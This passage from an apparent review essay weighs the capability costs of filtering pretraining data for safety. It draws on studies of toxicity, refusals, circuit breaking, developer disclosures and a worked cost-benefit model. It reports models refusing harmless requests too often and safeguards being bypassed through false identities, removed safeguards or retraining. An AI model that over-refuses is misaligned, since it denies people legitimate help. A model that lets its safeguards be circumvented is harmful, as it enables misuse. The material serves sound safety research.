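In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of data to study when to intervene. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models trained on the mixture with rewritten pages and refusals from the start. Others began with safe pages only and switched to the mixture after 20% or 60% of training, or never switched. They report higher capability with earlier interventions, but nearly all of the difference comes from two benchmarks.

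| Interventions begin after | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Average of the other five | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 12.7 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 37.2 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 6.1 | 48.2 | 36.7 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 5.5 | 47.5 | 35.6 |
| Never (safe pages only) | 6.0 | 4.9 | 48.4 | 36.1 |

The rise in TriviaQA could mean that the rewritten pages restored facts about wars, crimes and other subjects that the safe pages leave out. But when Maini and colleagues added rewritten pages to safe ones, TriviaQA fell from 34.6% to 33.0%. Their model trained only on safe pages also scored 34.6%, while the similar model in the other study scored 6.0%. Such a large gap probably comes from how the researchers ran the test, so the timing result needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as a gain in knowledge. The four models also have no counterpart trained on raw data, so comparing them shows how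 the start time affects capability, but not how much capability the interventions lose compared with leaving the data alone.

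## What damage do knowledge tests miss?

Most results so far come from asking base models short questions. Users, however, work with post-trained models and ask them to draft, summarise and judge text as well as recall facts. Filtering pretraining data could leave knowledge-test scores unchanged but make post-training less effective, or remove an ability that no test covers.

### Recognising harmful text

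Many platforms use language models to help forum moderators recognize abuse. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested whether filtering out toxic text weakens this ability. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web pages after deleting every page that scored above a chosen threshold on the Perspective API, a classifier for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity groups. Before each detection test, they fine-tuned the models on examples from that test's training set, so every model had the same chance to learn that test's definition of toxicity. The last three columns give the percentage change from the unfiltered model.

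| Pages removed | Data kept | Toxicity detection | Toxic text generated | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

The strictest filter halved the toxic output, but it also made the model worse at detecting toxicity, and fine-tuning didn't repair the damage. Detection got worse with every stricter threshold, on this corpus and a second one, so the decline is unlikely to be chance. The size of the loss depends heavily on the test. Under the strictest filter, accuracy fell by 8.6 points on the last round of DynaHate, which consists of deliberately difficult examples. It fell by only 0.9 points on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, so a study that used only ToxiGen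 would have found almost no loss.

Longpre and colleagues say that the drop in question answering may simply reflect the smaller amount of training data. The amount of data can't be the only thing about a filter that affects this score, because deleting the least toxic pages raised it, and a model trained after a quality filter deleted 54% of the data still scored 0.7% higher than the unfiltered model. But their explanation remains possible, because those filters removed different kinds of text.

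A model's lost ability to detect insults is hard to class as damage to either the target domain or an adjacent one. The developer wants a model that recognises insults but doesn't write them. The model learns both skills from the same pages, so even a perfect classifier couldn't remove one and keep the other.

### Controlling behaviour after pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They kept the amount of clean web text constant at about 20 billion tokens and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up between 5% and 25% of the training data. They trained two models of about a billion parameters on each mixture, using different random seeds.

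Adding 4chan posts made the base models more toxic, as expected, but the results were surprising when Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic. Their main method, steering, uses a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The probe finds the direction in those numbers that best separates toxic from harmless text. As the model writes, steering shifts the numbers away from the toxic end of that direction. The table shows the toxicity of the models' continuations of two sets of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the models' loss on ordinary web text.

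| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

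Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is misleading, because medium and strong steering also raised the loss more in the model trained on 4chan. A developer would adjust the strength until the output was acceptable, so the useful comparison is between losses at similar toxicity. To get below 20 on ToxiGen, the clean model needs strong steering, which leaves it with a loss of 2.88, while the 4chan model needs only weak steering and has a loss of 2.65. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, that gap is equivalent to about 80% of the training compute. The 4chan model's advantage is much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts. At a toxicity of about 20, its loss is 2.65 and the clean model's is 2.72, and at about 14 the losses are nearly equal.

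The benefit also depends on the kind of post-training. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts to 13.0 in the model with 10% toxic data but only to 29.7 in the model with no toxic data. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, the figures were 25.8 and 28.0. Steering became less effective again when the share of toxic data rose above 10%.

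Li and colleagues explain the result by how networks store ideas. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They measure the entanglement of feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the one for informal speech, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from informality. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and the difference shrank as the rare ones appeared more often in training. Toxicity would be a rare feature in a filtered corpus, so suppressing it would do more damage to everything else.

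The evidence from the real models fits but is less direct. On average, toxicity probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% toxic data than in the clean model. But more of its 384 attention heads gave very accurate probes, which matters because steering acts on only 30 selected heads.

A standard capability comparison would show none of this. The base models averaged 51% or 52% on eight common benchmarks, whatever their share of 4chan posts. The damage from using a clean corpus appears only when the developer tries to shape the finished model.

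### Refusing the right questions

A model that has never read about a subject might not notice when a user asks about it. Rathi and Radford tested whether this makes refusals harder to teach. They took their 1.8-billion-parameter models, already trained to chat, and trained them further to refuse consumer health questions in one sentence and to answer ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset normally. They repeated this refusal training with three seeds and used a stronger language model to count refusals on questions left out of the training.

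The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but it did not refuse ordinary instructions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did worst, refusing ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions. Exams did not reveal this problem, since that model scored about as well as the token-filtered models on the subjects it was supposed to keep.

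Document filtering doesn't always cause this problem. In a second version of the experiment, which trained the models to refuse with a single special marker instead of prose, the document-filtered model seldom refused ordinary instructions. A developer who saw the first result might therefore be able to fix the problem by changing the refusal training, without pretraining again.

Rathi and Radford think a filtered model learns to refuse by separating text it was trained on from text it wasn't. With token removal, the model has hardly ever processed words such as "catheter", so a question that contains them looks unfamiliar, and refusing unfamiliar questions is an easy rule to learn. Loss masking leaves those words visible, which makes them more familiar. The same reasoning may explain the document-filtered model's trouble with refusal, because many of its training documents still contained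 some medical text. It would also explain why toxicity is different, because most words in an insult also appear in harmless text, so the model can't rely on unfamiliar words.

If they are right, a filtered model should be able to tell medicine from other subjects but not one branch of medicine from another. They tested this with linear probes. Filtered models were only slightly worse than unfiltered ones at separating medical from non-medical words, and the gap closed as the models grew. But in models with 61 million parameters, token filtering made it much harder to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers.

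This could be a serious limit for a real bioweapons filter. A developer would want the finished model to answer a question about how flu vaccines work and refuse one about making a virus more dangerous, but a model for which all virology is equally unfamiliar may not be able to learn the difference. The limit might fade in larger models, as the gap between medicine and other subjects did. The refusal experiment doesn't settle the matter, because its two sets of questions were very different, and Rathi and Radford had removed medical questions from the ordinary set. Benign biology questions would be a harder test. Unnecessary refusals seem most likely there, because some of the vocabulary would be unfamiliar to the model.

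Adding refusals to the pretraining data could also make a model refuse too much. Sam and colleagues tested this by giving ordinary Alpaca requests to their models trained with rewritten pages and refusal dialogues. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. Models that got the interventions from the start, or after 20% of pretraining, complied slightly more often than those that got them later or not at all, so early exposure to refusals didn't make them overcautious. Because the experiment included no model trained on raw data, it can't show whether filtering itself increases refusals.

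The damage also depends on how a developer generates text from the model. In some runs, Sam and colleagues scattered a warning marker through the harmful pages used in pretraining. Their SafeBeam method then generates ten continuations in parallel and discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next. With this method, interventions that began earlier in pretraining led to modestly more refusals of ordinary requests, but a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful.

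### Open-ended answers

A multiple-choice exam doesn't measure whether a model still writes well. Rathi and Radford gave their chat models 3,000 ordinary instructions and had a stronger language model judge the responses for relevance, coherence and correctness. All the models did about equally well, though the filtered ones did very slightly worse. This result comes from a single seed, and models this small don't write very well to begin with, but it suggests that filtering out medicine left general writing ability mostly intact.

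The filtered models answered health questions much worse, as intended. The paper gives both 10 and 20 as the factor by which token filtering reduced correctness. The errors themselves are more troubling than the number. Asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models started discussing cold temperatures. The unfiltered model gave sensible answers to both questions.

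An invented answer and an honest "I don't know" both score zero on a knowledge test, but the invented answer is much worse for a user with a health question. If the lost knowledge is hazardous, a useless answer does the developer no harm. But a filter that also removes some ordinary biology could leave the model just as confident and wrong about ordinary biology. The developer would have to train the model to recognise what it doesn't know, which is another reason to test refusals on subjects close to the filter's target.

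### Using information supplied by the user

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models can still use biology text given in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert working from memory but trivial for one who had the abstract. The tested model saw only the question in the closed-book version and also saw the abstract in the open-book version. The filtered and unfiltered models all did well on the open-book version, so the filtered models could still read about the facts they had lost.

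This is a weakness if the aim is to prevent misuse, but it also lets a developer restore some of the benign uses that filtering takes away. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use papers only when serving trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get answers drawn from those papers, while the general public used the same model without the database. The restriction holds only if the provider runs the model on its own servers.

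The open-book test is easy, however, because every abstract contains the answer. A researcher may need a model to combine several papers, notice a flaw in a protocol or work out what to search for, which all require background knowledge that the filter may have removed. A more thorough filter might also make the model worse at understanding the text it is given. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could repeat medical terms from a question but almost always misused them. Those models were much smaller and had no passage to read, so this is only weak evidence of such damage.

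Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on the target subject, can block this route. When O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their filtered models, the models did poorly on the biology questions even with the abstract in the prompt. The researchers recommend combining filtering with circuit breaking for security, but biologists using the combined model would lose the help with reading papers that filtering alone preserves. A closed-book test would miss this loss. Circuit breaking in this study consisted of small add-on modules, so a provider could probably switch it off for trusted users.

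Rathi and Radford suggest a different kind of vetted access, in which the public gets the filtered model and approved users get a full version. They found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, and they infer that a developer could add the missing subject to a filtered model fairly efficiently instead of training the full version from scratch. That would give approved users the background knowledge that a database can't supply, though the developer would have to pay for the extra training and a second set of tests.

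### Removing knowledge and removing tendencies

These results seem to conflict. Filtering out biology gave O'Brien and colleagues a model that still lacked knowledge of the subject after a good deal of further training on it, while filtering out toxic text made models harder to control. Li and colleagues argue that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it, and Maini and colleagues had earlier reached a similar view. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is true of tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, but not of knowledge. They suggest that deleting the relatively few documents that contain a precise scientific fact keeps it out of the model, but that deleting the worst examples of abuse doesn't prevent abuse, because being abusive takes no precise knowledge.

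Sam and colleagues trained four base models, and the one trained only on safe pages was the least safe under ordinary sampling. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models of Maini and colleagues and found that filtering out harmful text didn't consistently make them more resistant to retraining.

But filtering does weaken some tendencies. Longpre and colleagues found that it halved toxic output, and Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI made misaligned choices less common. The toxicity results support the narrower claim that filtering reduces a tendency in the base model but can leave the developer with less control over what remains.

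Rathi and Radford's explanation for refusals depends instead on whether the target has its own vocabulary. The two accounts agree about virology, which is factual and full of rare terms, but not about financial fraud. How a scam works is factual knowledge, so on the first account a filter should remove it cleanly. But scams use the same words as ordinary business letters, so on the second account the filtered model would have trouble recognising one, much as it does with insults.

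The existing comparisons don't show which of the two accounts is right, because the biology models were several times as large as the toxicity models, and the researchers used different training data and measured different things. A fairer test would train three models on one corpus, with a body of facts removed for the first, a type of behaviour removed for the second and nothing removed for the third. After identical post-training, all three would take the same tests of recognition, refusal and open-ended answers. Repeating the experiment with facts that have no special vocabulary would show which account is closer to the truth.

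## Why do AI developers give this cost so much weight?

A developer considering a pretraining filter has to weigh an uncertain loss of capability against a safety benefit that other safeguards might also provide. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists data filtering among the common ways to limit what a model can do, with a caveat about effectiveness. Few developers have explained how they made the choice, so outsiders have to infer much of what they say about developers' motives.

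### What developers have disclosed

In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. According to Fortune (2025), the company wrote in the model card that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI had therefore already filtered the data for GPT-4o, a closed commercial model. In that statement, it did not say how much text the filter removed or what the model lost. A researcher, not the companies themselves, told Fortune that private companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risks.

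Meta wrote that the protections in its model Muse Spark start with "filtering the data the model learns from". The model still scores 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, compared with 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Meta judged that without safeguards such as refusals and monitoring, the model probably reached Meta's "high risk" category for chemistry and biology. That assessment already includes the effect of any pretraining filter, since a developer can't switch one off after training. The filter may have been narrow or aimed at other material.

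Older reports are no more specific. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on models from 2024 or earlier and found that the more recent ones describe their filters only in generic terms. Google's Gemini report, for example, mentions "safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies". The survey lists ten models, including Claude, GPT-4 and Amazon's Nova, under "not mentioned". It covers toxic and biased text, not weapons knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues found much the same for safety filtering in general, with some providers reporting it and none describing their methods.

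A developer's statement that it removes harmful content can hide large differences between filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples of web text. One word list removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men, while the Perspective API removed about 0.1% of each.

Some recent disclosures concern hacking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes leaving out collections of exploits, malware source code and operational tradecraft, and rates the model's autonomous offensive ability as "competent but clearly bounded". The Chinese developer Moonshot went further and published a comparison with and without the removed data.

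### Moonshot's comparison

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during post-training, although nobody had set out to train it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security content in the general midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. On an in-house test of writing working exploits for recently disclosed flaws, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material left in.

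That reduction is modest and doesn't make the model weak at hacking. Constantin's (2026) *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* gives 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, and 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek. The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that rival to below it. This fits the aim reported in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, which is to avoid releasing open weights that extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability.

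The 9.5 points are also the intended effect, not a capability cost. To measure the cost, Moonshot would have to compare the same two versions on ordinary programming and on defensive work, such as auditing old code. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, so it is still strong at programming, but the other version may have been stronger.

### Anthropic's reasons for not relying on filters

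Anthropic has given the fullest explanation of a decision against filtering. In 2026 an employee who works on preventing misuse wrote publicly that the company had considered filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't the right fit. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have improved them, but the employee expected that a filter strong enough to work would remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful for science. The employee also expected models that can search for information to depend less and less on what they learned in training. Anthropic instead uses classifiers that screen conversations, which it can update when users find a way around them.

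The employee was concerned about a much stricter filter than the one Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict that concern. They reported a useful filter with no significant loss of wanted abilities, but it left the model with two thirds of its above-chance score on WMDP, which someone worried about weapons could fairly call a small effect. The filter may have spared wanted abilities because it removed little. Nobody has published how much a much stricter filter would reduce the wanted abilities of a large commercial model.

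Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study, replied in a personal capacity that outsiders needed more evidence before changing their minds. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless text on related subjects, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The second question matters for capability loss because he credits such replacements with preventing most of the damage to benign knowledge in his own project. The employee's statement contained no figures and doesn't resolve these questions.

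A commenter in the same discussion gave another account, in which Anthropic filtered some weapons-related text for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the threshold at which its safety policy requires stronger protection, but the result was inconclusive. If that is right, a filter saves the developer the expense of building other safeguards only if it keeps the model safely below the threshold. If it falls even slightly short, the developer has to build them anyway, and even a small capability cost is then hard to justify.

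### Can a developer undo the choice?

Outsiders often suggest that developers avoid pretraining filters because mistakes are hard to correct. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, reports that changing the pretraining data takes access to the whole training pipeline, a great deal of computation and considerable expertise, while changing a control that operates while the model is running takes little of any of these. For example, if a classifier blocks questions about vaccine storage, the developer can adjust it after release, but restoring knowledge that a pretraining filter removed requires further training.

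That further training may take less compute than it sounds, though. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter deleted roughly 42 billion tokens of pretraining text, and one pass over it would add about 8% to the training run. The developer would also want to mix in ordinary text so that the model didn't forget other things, which would add more training. This would still take far less compute than starting again, and removing a subject from a finished model is harder than adding one.

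Filters are also useful partly because they are hard to reverse. In an attack simulation, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on 300 million tokens of documents related to biological threats, and the models still performed well below the unfiltered one. A developer repairing a mistake faces the same difficulty, but has the deleted text and can afford to train on over a hundred times as many tokens.

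A developer can also intervene later in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the company didn't have to repeat pretraining. But whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining was still in the network, which may be one reason the effect was modest.

### Competition and customers

Leading models score so closely that a small loss can change their order. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 43.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, compared with 42.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An intervention that lowered K3.1 Pro's score by one point would have moved it from first to second among the three. Most filtering studies couldn't reliably detect a loss that small, so their null results give developers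 little reassurance.

It is less clear that this fear drives decisions about filters. The Anthropic employee's explanation doesn't mention rankings. The losses measured so far are also mainly in subjects close to the target, while the tests developers advertise mostly cover coding, office work and general reasoning. Small gaps on such tests also aren't very reliable. Maier points out that Moonshot ran its own model at maximum effort and took some of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards and other companies' documents.

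Usefulness to specialists is a better-supported reason, because developers have stated it themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI wants its models to bring "significant advantages for defenders" in cybersecurity. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 27% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later. A filter that reversed this gain would remove an ability that OpenAI wants defenders to have, so the company chose refusal training, monitoring and a programme for trusted partners. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities that filtering may be unable to separate.

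Anthropic makes the same kind of argument about biology and chemistry. Neither company has said how much revenue comes from these users, so their disclosures don't show that they are protecting a valuable market. The employee spoke of the benefits of life-science research, which could matter to a company even if biologists brought in little money.

Some of the 2026 evidence about biologists and security workers losing access to models concerns refusals rather than pretraining filters. Meta reports no biology scores for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model refused too many of the questions. In Meta's own tests of harmless security requests, Muse Spark had a false-refusal score of 11.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 2.4%. These figures don't measure how a pretraining filter would affect capability, but they show that the usual alternative also makes models less useful. A developer should therefore compare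 a filter's capability cost with the requests that refusals and classifiers would wrongly block.

### Uncertainty before a large run

A developer must choose its pretraining data before it knows how a filter will affect the finished model. Smaller experiments help, but as the earlier sections showed, they can establish little about models thousands of times larger. O'Brien wrote that two non-profit research groups, EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, wanted to study how filtering's effects change with scale but didn't have enough compute.

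This excuse is weaker for large developers. Training one filtered and one unfiltered model of the size that O'Brien and colleagues used would take about 6.3 × 10²² operations, or 0.06% of a 10²⁶-operation run. Training such pairs at several sizes would still use only a small part of the compute budget. It would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, since the trend might change at sizes beyond the largest pair. Some companies may have already done this and kept the results private.

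Developers do accept delays for safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, and acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow releases. Developers may give more weight to a filter's capability cost because a company can end a delay when it has the evidence it wants, while a filter's damage lasts as long as the model and may go unnoticed until customers complain. OpenAI hasn't made this argument, and a six-month delay could easily cost a company more than a filter.

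### The case for filtering

The simplest argument for adoption is that the published costs on general tests are small and existing safeguards are easy to bypass. In October 2026 the London organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested 134 models with 627 requests that an attacker might make. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 models gave a complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who said they were safety researchers. Users can't extract knowledge that a model never had by lying about who they are. The organisation recommends filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data, but its test didn't compare filtered models with unfiltered ones, so it is better evidence that existing safeguards are weak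 than that filtering would help.

O'Brien's answer to the loss of useful biology is that the people who pose the risk and the people who need the knowledge are mostly different. Misuse could come from anyone among the general public, while relatively few scientists need dual-use details. Like Rathi and Radford, he would give the missing knowledge only to approved users, in his case by branching one filtered base model after midtraining:

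1. The general model gets ordinary post-training. It might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate, and more than 99% of users would get this version.
2. The dual-use model first trains on the text that the filter removed, along with other sensitive material, and then gets the same post-training. Only registered users, such as biologists, can use it.

The extra pretraining might amount to around 8% of the original run if the filter resembled the strict one above, and less if it were more precise. The split works only if the general model keeps enough ordinary biology for students, nurses and others who never register, so damage to adjacent subjects still matters, although branching reduces it.

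If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can serve both groups of users with one unfiltered model and restrict what each can access, which is cheaper than branching. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) cites OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which check who users are before giving them access to advanced security abilities. Branching adds protection when someone breaks the safeguards on the public version, because that version lacks the dual-use knowledge, but it doesn't help if someone steals the weights of the dual-use version.

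### How long would the protection last?

A filter's capability cost lasts for the life of the model, even if an attack later removes the filter's benefit. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested, including filters, withstood an attack that combined further training with documents supplied in the prompt.

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that he worried his earlier work had been too optimistic. In 2025 he had assumed that a model that had to look things up would give an attacker little help, because the attacker could read the same documents. By 2026 he was running AI agents around the clock to automate his own experiments, and they helped him greatly even though he could do the work himself. An agent that reads hazardous papers and acts on them could help an attacker in the same way.

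Work on biological models raises a different doubt, about whether filtering fully removes harmful knowledge. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* presents BioRiskEval, a framework for testing models trained on DNA and protein sequences. Researchers from Scale AI, Princeton and other organisations found that harmful knowledge can persist in the inner layers of these models after filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. DNA from harmless organisms follows many of the same patterns as DNA from pathogens, so a sequence model may infer more of what was filtered out than a language model could infer about a missing laboratory method. Filtered language models should therefore be tested in the same way, but this result isn't evidence that they would fail.

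Small groups can also retrain models. *Feyospace-v1* describes a seven-person team that built a full post-training programme to improve the cyber skills of open-weight models, including abilities that earlier training had left hidden or weakened. The team wasn't trying to defeat a pretraining filter, and teaching a model a subject from nothing is harder than recovering one it has already learned. But a developer who filters an open model's pretraining data should still expect people to try to teach the model what was removed.

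### Open-weight and closed developers

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes five safeguards that developers use: pretraining data filtering, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and evaluations before deployment. A closed developer can use all five and adjust most of them later. Monitoring and access control largely stop working once people can run a model on their own machines. Post-training safeguards remain, but users can remove them. Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 models whose safeguards had been removed in this way, and all 13 failed.

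An open-weight developer can't recall the weights if a safeguard fails, and data filtering is among the few protections that remain in every copy of the model. The same capability cost therefore brings more safety than it would for a developer with more alternatives. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, names training data curation and audits with full access to the model as two of the most important techniques for managing open-weight risk.

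The disclosures loosely fit this reasoning. Moonshot explained its cuts by citing the open release, and OpenAI's clearest statement about filtering is in the card for an open-weight model. But OpenAI had first used those filters on a closed model, and Meta says it filtered data for Muse Spark, which it launched inside its own assistant.

A company may also decide after training to release a model's weights. In April 2026, Meta accepted Muse Spark's remaining risk for use within Meta AI, where Meta could refuse requests and monitor users. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that by August Meta was promising to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. A developer that might do this has a reason to filter its pretraining data even while its models are closed, because it can't add the filter after training.

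### A worked decision

Suppose that a developer is planning a training run that costs T = $1 billion. It expects R = $200 million in revenue from biologists and chemists over the model's life. A filter would reduce general ability by a compute-equivalent cost c and drive away a share s of the scientific revenue. On the other side, there is a probability p that someone uses the model to cause a disaster worth H = $10 billion despite the other safeguards, and the filter prevents a share r = 30% of such cases. Filtering is worthwhile if

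r × p × H > c × T + s × R.

These numbers are all invented. If p is 1% for a closed model, the benefit is $30 million, and if p is 5% for an open-weight model with fewer other safeguards, the benefit is $150 million.

| Assumed cost | c | s | Total cost | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 2% | $14 million | Filter | Filter |
| Middle | 2% | 20% | $60 million | Don't filter | Filter |
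| High | 5% | 70% | $190 million | Don't filter | Don't filter |

Published results on general ability are compatible with the top row. The Anthropic employee's account of what an effective filter would do to science is closer to the bottom row. Two developers who agreed about every risk in the example could still decide differently if they assumed different values of s, which nobody has measured in a commercial model.

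Branching can change whether filtering is worthwhile. Suppose a second, hosted version for vetted scientists costs 8% of the training run and recovers 90% of the lost revenue. In the high-cost case, the total falls to $144 million (50 + 14 + 80), and filtering becomes just worthwhile for the open-weight developer. Filtering would not be worthwhile if the branch needed twice as much training. In the middle case, branching costs $80 million and recovers $36 million in revenue.

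The decision is just as sensitive to p. If the chance of a disaster with the closed model were 0.4%, the benefit would be $12 million and the developer wouldn't filter even at the lowest cost. The calculation also counts all $10 billion of harm, though most of it would fall on other people. A developer that expected to bear a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, would value the closed model's filter at $3 million. Because it would still bear the full capability cost, it would reject the filter in every row.
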